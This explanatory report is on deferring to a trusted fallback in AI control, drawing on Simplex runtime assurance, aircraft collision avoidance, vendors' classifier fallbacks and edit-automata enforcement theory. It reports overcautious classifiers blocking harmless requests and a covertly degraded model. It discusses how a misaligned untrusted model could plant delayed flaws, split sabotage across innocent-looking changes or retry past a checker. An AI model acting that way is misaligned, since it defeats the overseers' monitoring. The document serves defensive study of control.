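The advanced controller proposes one command. The baseline controller, which may itself be faulty, builds a plan that starts with that command and ends in a state where the machine can stay safe forever. A car might pull over and stop, and a group of aircraft might fly in circles that do not cross. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last plan it stored. The machine therefore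 always has a safe plan to follow, provided that it had one at the start and that the simulation is accurate.

A decision module could meet this standard by rejecting every new plan, so the researchers also prove a *transparency* theorem. The system always carries out the advanced controller's commands if every one of those commands is recoverable, the baseline always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

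In one simulation of the design, seven robots on a circle had to cross to the opposite side. Partway through, the baseline controller produced a plan in which two robots' paths crossed, so the decision module rejected it and used the stored plan. In another simulation, with twelve robots, the module rejected ten proposals. All twelve reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

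The aircraft tests used a detailed model of the F-16 fighter. The advanced controller sent every aircraft straight through the centre of a circle, and the baseline controller was a set of neural networks adapted from a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. Black-box Simplex was set to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart. With three aircraft, the minimum separation was 175 feet under the networks alone and 1,602 feet under black-box Simplex. With fifteen, two aircraft collided under the networks alone, while black-box Simplex kept them all at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

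Both systems were safe with four aircraft. The networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while black-box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other. Black-box Simplex did better because its aircraft met the requirement with smaller detours. A developer who judged a fallback only by its safety margin would have preferred the networks.

### A backup that pilots would leave on

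F-16s have carried a related system since 2014, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in which the pilot is the unverified controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

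The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery started now, and starts the recovery when that path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain. To decide how late the recovery could start, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds: a recovery that starts with less time than that to spare does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

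The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. For example, the recovery must not start during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn the system off. One pilot thought that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection. A shop's developer could likewise turn off a fallback that kept replacing good code with clumsy code.

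### A fallback without a proof

In their research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose putting a Simplex layer around vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. The model can propose actions only while a monitor finds that the conditions for safety hold. They still require a verified controller, such as one that brakes or hovers, to take over when those conditions do not hold.

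A trusted language model has no such verification. The developer instead has test results and reasons to think that the model is too weak to do serious deliberate harm. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *recovery* controllers, which only get the machine out of danger, from *reversionary* controllers, which take over the rest of the work at lower performance. In deferral, the trusted model has the harder, reversionary job, because it has to write the refund button itself.

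The shop's nearest equivalent to braking is to keep the current version of the site running and release nothing new. If that version is safe, customers only have to wait for their button. The developer can hold back a suspicious change, then have the trusted model write a replacement, with time to test it. Waiting can do harm, though, because the change might repair a security hole that criminals are already using.

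The black-box variant can do without a verified baseline only because it can check whole plans against an accurate model of the machine. Automatic tests check code in a similar way, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. A developer who could reliably check that a refund button was harmless would not need to trust the AI model that wrote it.

*Soteria* (2026) gets closer to such a check for agents, language models that act by calling software tools. Before the agent calls any tool, the system verifies its plan against formal rules, and a monitor blocks violations while the plan runs. In the tests, no violations occurred with any model, and the task completion rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. But people still have to help turn policies into formal rules and validate them, and the proof assumes that the tools behave as described.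 The shop could write a rule that no refund may exceed the original payment, but a proof that the code obeys it would not cover harms that nobody had written a rule against.

*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models' advice on running industrial plants, borrows the separation between an untrusted adviser and an independent judge but explicitly does not claim the formal guarantees. A developer who defers to a trusted model is in much the same position, with the separation but without the guarantees.

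Even a good backup adds cost, complexity and parts that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller would meet the requirements. If the trusted model is about as good as the untrusted one at rewording pages, the shop can give it that work from the start.

### When nobody knows where the boundary is

For the car, a few numbers determine which states are recoverable, but nobody has an equivalent formula for an online shop. Zheng and colleagues call the difficulty of making informal requirements precise a *specification bottleneck*. It affects physical systems too, because a machine cannot check even "maintain a safe distance" without a context. They also warn that a threshold estimated from tests is not a formal guarantee. A suspicion score of 0.8 is such a threshold and, unlike 56.6 metres, does not indicate whether the fallback still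 has time to work.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on what any checker can do when it cannot see the whole situation. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Let α be the chance of permitting it in the dangerous situation and β the chance of refusing it in the safe one. Let δ measure how well the available evidence separates the two, from 0 if it looks the same in both to 1 if it always tells them apart. Then

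α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If δ is 0.2 and the developer wants α to be at most 1%, the checker must refuse the action in at least 79% of the cases where it is safe. No choice of threshold can avoid this. The developer can look for better evidence or make the dangerous situation impossible, for example by giving the refund code no access to card details.

Wan and colleagues also show how retries weaken a checker. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 5% of dangerous proposals, and its mistakes are independent. If a model can submit up to ten dangerous proposals, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty, it is 92%. This can happen even if the model intends no harm, because trying again after a rejection is a normal way to use a checker. Anyone who lets an untrusted model resubmit rejected code should therefore not judge each attempt in isolation.

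Their remedy is to work out a set of permitted actions without relying on the model's output, and to switch to the fallback if the model proposes anything outside that set. If every action in the set is safe, it doesn't matter how many proposals the model makes or how it selects them. The guarantee holds even if the model is replaced, provided that the model can't bypass the check and the fallback is certified. Small risks still add up. If the set has a 0.001% chance of containing something unsafe at each decision, the bound on the total risk over 10,000 decisions is 10%, plus whatever risk remains in the fallback. For most code, nobody can list the safe outputs in advance, although a developer can restrict which files and tools the model may use.

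### Steps that cannot be taken back

The Simplex proof also requires the system to start in a state from which the backup controller can recover. A car's current position and speed are enough to show whether it can stop, regardless of how it was driven earlier. But a shop's code may already contain a flaw that the untrusted model planted last month. Replacing today's output with the trusted model's does not remove that flaw, and the new code may even depend on it.

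Software has an advantage over a car, since a developer can often restore an earlier version. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns an agent's context and working environment to an earlier checkpoint, and lets the agent keep a memory of what went wrong. The outside world is harder to restore. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats an agent's context as always reversible, but the effects of its actions as only partly reversible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and that the ability to undo outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

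Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must not need another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. They sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes by how hard their actions are to undo. The lowest class, which includes tools that only read data, has 333 tools, and the highest, which includes those that disclose information to outsiders, has 115. Only 31 are in the class for exact restoration. The labels are drafts. One author reviewed 148 of them with AI help, agreeing with 75 and rating 67 tools as harder to undo than labelled.

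Their experiments show that a restoration can bring back the earlier state and still do damage. When an agent had edited a file and a colleague had then added to it, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work. Deleting a database table that the agent had created made the database look as it had before, but also removed a row that someone else had since added. In the shop, that row could be a customer's order. A procedure that merged the two sets of changes preserved later work when it was in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

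Restoring one part can also require changes in another. Phan and colleagues studied a rover that must turn back while it still has enough battery to reach its last charging station. When its mission planner switches to the baseline and heads for the charger, its navigation system has to switch as well, because only the baseline navigator guarantees a route within the energy budget. Similarly, if the shop's developer restores an old payment module, they may also have to remove the refund button that the untrusted model wrote for the newer module.

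Just as a car has a last safe point to brake, the shop has a last safe point to defer, just before an effect that nobody can reverse. Once a faulty refund button has exposed card details, removing it protects only the customers who have not yet used it. Before suspicious code reaches real customers, the developer should therefore run it on a copy of the shop with invented ones and decide whether to defer. This works only if the developer notices the flaw during the trial, and they could miss one that stays inactive until a certain date.

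## Products that hand flagged requests to a weaker model

A company that sells access to a strong model can defer to a weaker one before the strong model produces anything. A *classifier*, a smaller AI system trained to recognise certain kinds of content, checks each request. If it flags one, the weaker model answers instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch. Anthropic calls this a *fallback* and uses it in its strongest public models. OpenAI used a similar arrangement in early 2026 but uses other methods for its newer models.

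These systems guard against misuse by users, not against misaligned models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats malicious users and misaligned models as separate routes to serious harm. OpenAI guards against misaligned models with alignment training and with monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or stop a task. The fallback products therefore show how much work is lost and how much customers are annoyed when requests are deferred, but not how well deferral would work against a misaligned model, which could hide a flaw in its answer to an innocent request.

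The weaker model is useful here because it is less capable. It may be as likely as the strong model to answer a dangerous question, but its answer should be less useful to an attacker.

### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, named Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5's classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts by outsiders to distil Claude into rival models. Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered the flagged requests.

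Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes a product head at Anthropic who said the new model was 10 to 20 points ahead of Opus 4.8 and other leading models. If 5% of sessions lost that much, the average loss across all sessions would be between 0.5 and 1 point. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the flagged sessions were typical and that the weaker model handled each one in full.

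The average also hides differences between users. Most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to the weaker model, so a biologist could lose the new model's whole advantage in nearly every session while a novelist lost nothing. The classifiers also flagged some plainly harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a switch to the weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

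### The limit users could not see

Fable 5 had one more restriction, which Anthropic disclosed in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes its safety testing. When a request appeared to concern frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answer less useful without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to Goldman, the company argued that the restriction avoided helping those most willing to break its terms of use.

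Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that a model which "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". According to Understanding AI, others worried that academics could no longer measure the model properly.

The small percentage does not resolve this complaint, because users could not tell which 0.03% of answers to distrust. Someone whose training code ran badly might spend days looking for their own mistake. A researcher comparing models might record the weakened answers as the limit of Fable 5's ability. With a visible fallback, both would know to try another tool. Secrecy does keep rule-breakers from learning that the classifier has caught them, so they are less likely to reword the request. But it also gives honest users reason to doubt every answer in the affected field.

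By the end of the day after launch, Anthropic had apologised, said it had made the wrong trade-off, and begun sending these requests openly to Opus 4.8. This addressed the objection to secrecy, but not the complaint from Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same.

Disclosure also matters when a company uses deferral internally. If the people maintaining an online shop do not know which model wrote a piece of code, they cannot tell whether a series of clumsy changes came from the untrusted model or the trusted model that replaced it.

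### Stricter in July, narrower in August

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the model's return on 1 July with a stricter classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

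The extra safety was probably small. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 and several other weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found in the Amazon report. Handing a request to a weaker model prevents harm only if that model lacks the dangerous ability or refuses to use it.

The company had set its classifiers to flag many requests that it knew were probably harmless, which it calls a *safety margin*. A request has to look clearly safe to reach Fable 5, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches only harmless material. Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model.

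Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update to the classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Staff rewrote the rules that define permitted and restricted content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

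Anthropic started with a broad classifier because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everybody, including the many users who never ask about biology. The possible harm was also catastrophic, so *H* in the deferral inequality was very large and the threshold very low. The company could loosen an overcautious filter later, but it could not take back help already given to someone making a weapon.

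Whether this was unfair to biologists depends on the alternative. They lost little compared with a delayed release, since they could keep using Opus 4.8 either way. But a precise classifier would have given them the better model for everyday questions two months earlier, and professional researchers are still waiting.

Narrowing a classifier doesn't necessarily make it less safe. Suppose the old one flagged 1,000 biology requests, of which 100 were harmful or dual-use (useful for both good and harmful ends). If the new one flags 150 and still catches all 100, false alarms fall from 900 to 50, and the share of flags that are justified rises from 10% to 67%. If it catches only 80, part of the drop in flags comes from missing 20 harmful or dual-use requests. Flags fall by 85% in both cases, so the 85% figure can't distinguish between them. On whether the new classifier misses more of these requests,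 Anthropic says only that it still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

Finding false alarms also has a drawback, since it can mean storing customers' traffic. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find harmless requests that the classifiers had flagged.

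### OpenAI's flagged accounts

OpenAI had started four months earlier with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, which it did because tests could not rule out that level of capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which assesses how dangerous it is. OpenAI routed some of the high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less skilled at cyberattacks.

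The system card gives error rates for the reasoning model on deliberately difficult examples. The model caught 88.8% of the responses it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of the responses it flagged belonged in the restricted categories, or about three false alarms for every correct flag. For users' prompts, it caught 77.8%, and 37.1% of its flags were correct. Ordinary traffic could give better or worse figures, because most requests are easier to judge but dangerous ones are rarer. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to miss fewer dangerous requests.

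Some users discovered the routing themselves. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying customer reports that the model became slower and felt different one afternoon in February. The customer checked the logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. OpenAI had disclosed the practice in the system card, but its products did not yet show a notice. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user accused the company of locking people out with false cybersecurity flags. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI promised notices in all its coding products within days.

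The same page announced a plan to move, in most cases, from checks on accounts to checks on requests, which can greatly reduce the number of requests sent to the weaker model. Suppose a programmer sends 200 requests in a week and ten of them look like hacking. A request-level rule sends only those ten to the weaker model, while an account-level rule may send everything after the first few suspicious ones, including requests to rename a variable or fix a typo.

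Account-level rules exist because a single request may reveal little. An attacker can split a campaign into steps that each look harmless, and OpenAI lists this as a risk that remains despite its safeguards. OpenAI also found that the risk of serious cyberattacks is easier to judge from whole operations than from separate actions. A developer using deferral against a misaligned model would have the same problem if the model spread a flaw over several innocent-looking changes.

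The pairing of GPT-5.3-Codex with GPT-5.2 has ended. By early June, ChatGPT subscribers could no longer use either model in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and KenkoGeek (2026) was asking on the company's developer forum for GPT-5.3-Codex to be brought back.

For its successor GPT-5.6, OpenAI holds back a suspicious response while an additional automated check runs, then releases or withholds it. A user who does not want to wait may be able to retry with Luna, a faster and less capable version, but the product will not switch models without telling the user. If an account makes many risky requests, the additional checks may run for a while on everything it sends to the stronger versions. The account's record still affects how much checking a response gets, but no longer determines which model writes it. Innocent users therefore lose time instead of answer quality. This trade-off is good if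 the check is quick and accurate and rarely withholds harmless answers.

OpenAI moved further away from deferral with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. The same model answers everyone, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained it to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high-risk. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a blunter measure for customers who build on its models, temporary loss of access. This can affect a customer's whole organisation. If the customer labels its traffic with an identifier for each end user, OpenAI can instead suspend one person after warnings and human review.

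### What falls back, and for how long

How Anthropic handles a flagged request depends on its subject and on the model the user chose. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describe the following arrangements.

| Flagged subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
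| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Frontier AI development | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |

The choice of fallback depends on how capable each model is in a given field, as the biology row shows. Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to serious risk, so it can answer biology questions itself, under safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8, and can serve as the fallback for stronger models. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 improved enough that it needs a fallback too.

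Opus 5 and 5.5 block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning instead of handing them to a weaker model. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, likewise recommends no fallback model for such requests and advises rewording them. This is plausibly because Anthropic is protecting the reasoning itself, and a weaker Claude model would still reveal some. Deferral suits cases where the harm depends on an ability that the fallback lacks, and refusing is simpler in other cases.

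In Anthropic's apps, the weaker model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, and the flagged request is still part of the conversation. They also check files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious. For software that uses the fallback service, Anthropic records which model took over and sends later requests in that conversation straight to it for about an hour. This avoids paying for another attempt that the classifier would predictably stop.

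A false alarm affects more answers when the switch to the weaker model persists. If a classifier wrongly flags the fifth message of a twenty-message conversation and the user does nothing, the weaker model writes sixteen answers instead of one. The share of sessions with a fallback is therefore a poor guide to the share of answers that come from the weaker model. Developers measuring deferral in an AI control system should count the outputs that were replaced.

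A classifier can also fire when the strong model is partway through an answer. If the service streams the answer to the software, the weaker model reads what the strong one has written and continues from there. If the service sends the answer all at once, it drops the unfinished text and the weaker model starts again. Continuing from the unfinished text saves work and may be acceptable when the suspect is the user. It would be a mistake against a misaligned model, because the text that the weaker model keeps could contain the harmful part.

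A flagged request still gets a refusal if the weaker model is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit, so Anthropic advises customers to reserve enough capacity for the refusals they expect. In Anthropic's apps, fallback to the weaker model is on by default. If a user turns it off, a flagged request pauses the conversation. Customers who build their own software have to turn fallback on.

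Anthropic charges for requests that its classifiers stop before any output if the subject is biology, frontier AI development or extraction of reasoning, the areas where it measured the fewest false alarms as of September 2026. It does not charge for requests stopped over cybersecurity, which suggests that false alarms are still more common there.

### Verified users

Better classifiers cannot remove every false alarm, because the same words can come from people with opposite intentions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could be the first step in repairing the code or attacking it. Both companies therefore give some users more freedom after checking who they are.

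Identity checks help by lowering the probability that the person behind a request intends harm. Suppose one in 100 people who send an ambiguous request intends harm, and verification keeps out nine in ten of those people but none of the others. Among verified users who send it, about one in 1,000 intends harm, so the same request may now fall below the threshold for deferral.

OpenAI started its programme alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could apply for whole teams. The customer in *Ask HN* reported that the rerouting came back even after verification. The programme's later form, Daybreak, has tighter conditions, which The Next Web lists as identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions to approved uses and a legal attestation. Approval for its basic tier, Daybreak Blue, covers only a particular person or service using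 a particular model and product. Access to OpenAI's specialist cybersecurity models, under Daybreak Red, requires a separate approval.

Anthropic also grants exemptions by subject. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. It now runs separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. A verified organisation can use Opus 5 with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, but this doesn't yet extend to Opus 5.5.

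OpenAI acknowledges that a malicious person may pass these programmes' checks. The programmes also offer little help with misalignment, because a hospital's identity documents are good evidence of the hospital's intentions but not of the intentions of the model it uses.

### What a better fallback is worth

The loss from a fallback depends on how far behind the weaker model is, and that gap shrank in July 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of economically useful tasks. Opus 5 scored 61, Fable 5 with fallback scored 60, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59. Opus 5 also cost less than Fable 5, averaging $2.03 per task against $2.75.

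On this measure, replacing Fable 5 with Opus 5 does not lower performance. On CursorBench, a separate coding test, Fable 5 scored 70.5% and Opus 5 scored 70%. Falling back to Opus 5 on a random 5% of those tasks would lower the score by about 0.025 points, compared with 1.5 points for the online shop at the same rate. When the loss is this small, a developer can tolerate far more false alarms.

However, the index makes the fallback look somewhat better than it is. Fable 5's score already includes answers from a weaker model, so Fable 5 alone might have done better. Opus 5 is also worse at recalling facts and more prone to making them up. Most importantly, the index averages over ordinary work, while Anthropic chose the fallback for its lack of ability on the kinds of requests it receives. For a virologist, the relevant gap between the models is in virology, and that gap has to stay wide for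 the safeguard to work. Requests about offensive cybersecurity still go to the older Opus 4.8.

Opus 5 shows that a model can be strong in general but weaker in a chosen field. Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of its training. Someone choosing a trusted model for AI control would similarly want one that writes excellent code but could not sabotage it. That is harder to arrange, because hiding a flaw in a payment system takes largely the same skill as writing a good payment system.

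## What rewriting can enforce that stopping cannot

A product with a fallback replaces the strong model's answer with the weaker model's, while trusted editing can change only part of it. The trusted model might delete one line of the refund button's code, add a check and leave the rest alone. Security researchers studied a simpler form of this in the early 2000s. They asked what a monitor can guarantee if it watches a program's actions one at a time and can stop the program, drop actions or add them. The guarantees turned out to depend more on whether the monitor can delay actions than on how it changes them.

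### Monitors that can only stop a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analysed monitors that can respond to a forbidden action only by ending the program before the action happens. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Such a monitor can, for example, enforce a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has to remember only whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor ends the program if the program then tries to send a message.

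Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite step, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair the breach. The rule about messages qualifies, because nobody can unsend a message. The rule that a customer who pays must receive the goods is not a safety property, because the seller could always deliver later. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

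The restriction arises because the monitor sees only what the program has done so far. If an unfinished sequence breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop the program there, since the program might do nothing more. But stopping also prevents any later actions that would have made the full sequence comply.

A monitor cannot enforce even some safety properties by stopping the program. It cannot guarantee that no customer waits more than ten seconds, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Other rules concern more than one run. Whether a web page leaks a secret can depend on whether a different secret would have changed the page, and a monitor that observes only one run cannot make that comparison.

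### Soundness and transparency

A monitor that blocks every action breaks no rule about what a program may do, but it is useless. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) therefore requires a monitor to be both *sound*, meaning that everything it outputs obeys the policy, and *transparent*, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any sequence of actions that already obeys the policy.

Soundness roughly corresponds to safety in AI control, and transparency to usefulness. Always using the trusted model's code is sound if that code is harmless, but it isn't transparent, because it also discards the untrusted model's good work. Using the untrusted model unchecked is transparent but not sound. A missed flaw violates soundness, and a false alarm that changes good code violates transparency. Transparency applies only to acceptable sequences, so it doesn't require the monitor to save any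 part of a bad output, although saving the good part is the main reason to edit instead of deferring.

Ligatti and colleagues consider a strict and a loose way to preserve meaning. In *precise enforcement*, the monitor passes each action of an acceptable sequence before it looks at the next. In *effective enforcement*, the monitor's output only has to be equivalent to its input. For example, closing a file twice may be equivalent to closing it once, and the order in which a program opens two files may not matter.

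### Four machines at a market stall

Ligatti and colleagues modelled monitors as *automata*, abstract machines that change state as they read each action. Their main example is a market that sells apples. Customers must pay for each apple they take, either beforehand or immediately afterwards, and the two orders are equivalent. Paying without taking an apple also counts as incomplete. Suppose an honest customer takes an apple, pays and then browses, while a thief takes an apple and then browses.

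A *truncation automaton*, like Schneider's monitors, can only pass an action or end the program. If it passes "take" and the customer does nothing more, an unpaid apple has left the stall. If it ends the program at "take", an honest customer never gets to pay. Ending the program is therefore the only sound choice, but it is not transparent.

A *suppression automaton* can also drop a single action and let the program continue. If it drops "take", it cannot restore the action when the payment arrives, so it has to drop the payment too, and customers can browse but cannot buy anything. Suppression works better when the dropped action was unnecessary. Suppose users must authenticate to log in, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one is equivalent to the authenticated one alone. The automaton can then drop every unauthenticated login, which keeps out users who never authenticate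 and makes no difference to those who later do.

An *insertion automaton* can add actions or end the program, but it cannot drop an action and continue. It can charge for the apple before handing it over, so a thief cannot take it without paying. But when an honest customer's own payment arrives, the automaton must either let the customer pay twice or end the program, which prevents anything the customer wanted to do next. Insertion works when repeating the added action does no harm. On a San Francisco cable car, passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding, and showing it twice is harmless. An insertion automaton can therefore enforce this rule by inserting a showing of the ticket before anyone boards, whereas a suppression automaton cannot enforce it. Insertion automata cannot enforce the login rule, however.

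An *edit automaton* can both drop and insert actions. It holds back "take" and waits for the next action. If that action is the payment, it releases both. Otherwise, it issues a warning and the customer doesn't get the apple.

| Machine | Output for the honest customer (take, pay, browse) | Output for the thief (take, browse) |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | nothing | nothing |
| Suppression | browse | browse |
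| Insertion | pay, take, then the program ends | pay, take, browse |
| Edit | take, pay, browse | warning |

### The extra power comes from waiting

Ligatti and colleagues proved that, for programs that eventually finish, edit automata can effectively enforce any property of a single run that a computer can check, provided that doing nothing satisfies the property. The automaton drops every action until the whole sequence so far satisfies the property, then inserts everything it has dropped. If the sequence never satisfies the property again, the output is the longest beginning of the sequence that did.

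The advantage disappears if the monitor has to work in lockstep with a program that might do anything. In that case, all four machines can enforce exactly the safety properties. In the apple example, "take" alone is unacceptable, so the monitor must have changed something if the program ends there. But "take, pay" is acceptable, so the monitor must already have passed "take" unchanged in case payment followed. It can't meet both requirements, because it has to act on "take" before the program either pays or ends.

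Deferral drops the untrusted model's action and inserts the trusted model's. Schneider had already noted that replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one does not materially change what a monitor can enforce. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a similar result for language-model agents that use tools. If a gate can check its rules perfectly but must decide on each action before that action takes irreversible effect, it can enforce only safety properties, whether or not it can substitute actions. Substitution can still make the system more useful, because a harmless replacement may let the task continue where a block would have ended it. But for editing to enforce rules that stopping cannot, the developer will have to hold outputs back until the whole sequence is ready.

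Restricting the program beforehand also helps with enforcement. Suppose every program on a system acquires a resource, uses it at most twice and then releases it, and the owner now wants to allow only one use. A suppression automaton can enforce this even in lockstep by dropping the second use, because the program is certain to release the resource afterward. A truncation automaton cannot, because ending the program would leave the resource unreleased. A shop's developer could get a similar benefit by accepting the untrusted model's changes only in a fixed format, such as one that requires instructions for reversing every database change.

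### Actions that cannot wait

The edit automaton can hold back the apple because the customer doesn't need it until the sale is complete. Many actions cannot be held back this way. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) gives the example of a program that sends an email and acts on the reply. The monitor cannot pretend to send the email, see what the program does with the reply, and then decide whether to actually send it. It cannot safely delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens. A monitor also cannot insert an action it is unable to perform, such as a payment that requires a secret key it does not have.

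Ray's example is a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that has to decide immediately cannot enforce it, because the confirmation may never come if the gate lets the payment through, and blocking the payment may stop a valid purchase.

The shop's code is easier to hold back than most actions, because a change can wait in a queue without affecting customers. But a coding agent also runs commands, and it needs the result of each to choose the next. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, can carry out a program's actions where nobody outside sees them and release them only once the sequence proves acceptable. Testing suspicious code on a copy of the shop works similarly, but the test fails where the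 code depends on something outside the copy, such as a bank's response to a real payment.

### Programs that never finish

A web server may run indefinitely, so a monitor cannot wait for it to finish. Apart from one unusual case, the rules that edit automata can enforce on such programs without changing acceptable sequences are *renewal properties*. An endless run satisfies a renewal property if and only if it keeps returning to points at which everything so far is acceptable. An endless series of complete apple purchases does this, because each sale ends at such a point, where the monitor can release the actions it has held. Every safety property is also a renewal property.

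The rule that a program must eventually close everything it opens is not a renewal property. A program could open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, and so on forever. It would close every file, but after the first step at least one file would always be open. A monitor that waited for all files to be closed would never release anything. A busy shop's monitor could have the same problem if it waited until every order was settled, because new orders would keep arriving before the old ones were complete.

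Holding actions back also takes memory. An edit automaton may have to store a long sequence of actions before it can release any of them, although Schneider thought that realistic security rules would need only modest amounts of memory. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) cites a result that, among the rules a machine with finite memory can check, edit automata with a fixed number of states can enforce those for which every loop in the checking machine passes through an acceptable point. Without such a point, the program could repeat the loop any number of times, and the monitor would have to remember every action.

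Lanotte and colleagues chose rules of this kind for industrial controllers. The rules suit these devices because each controller repeats a short cycle of reading sensors and issuing commands. They tested the monitors on a simulated water-treatment plant with five kinds of malware in its controllers. In their design, the monitor is a separate device with no internet or USB access, so the controller can receive upgrades and communicate with the outside world without giving malware a way to change the monitor. A developer would similarly need to keep an untrusted model from changing the code that checks it.

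### The machine in the drawing and the machine in the proof

In *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, Bielova and Massacci (2008) tried, as an exercise, to use Ligatti and colleagues' general theorem to prove that the market automaton from the same work enforced its policy. They failed because the automaton that Ligatti and colleagues had drawn was different from the one that their proof constructs.

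The two machines produce the same output for acceptable sequences, apart from the order of taking and paying, but different output for bad ones. Suppose a customer takes one apple, browses without paying, then pays for two apples and takes them. The hand-drawn machine issues a warning and then allows the purchase of two apples. The machine from the proof outputs nothing, because the sequence went wrong at the start and can never become acceptable. It can only cut a bad sequence back to its longest acceptable beginning, which Bielova and Massacci call "amputation".

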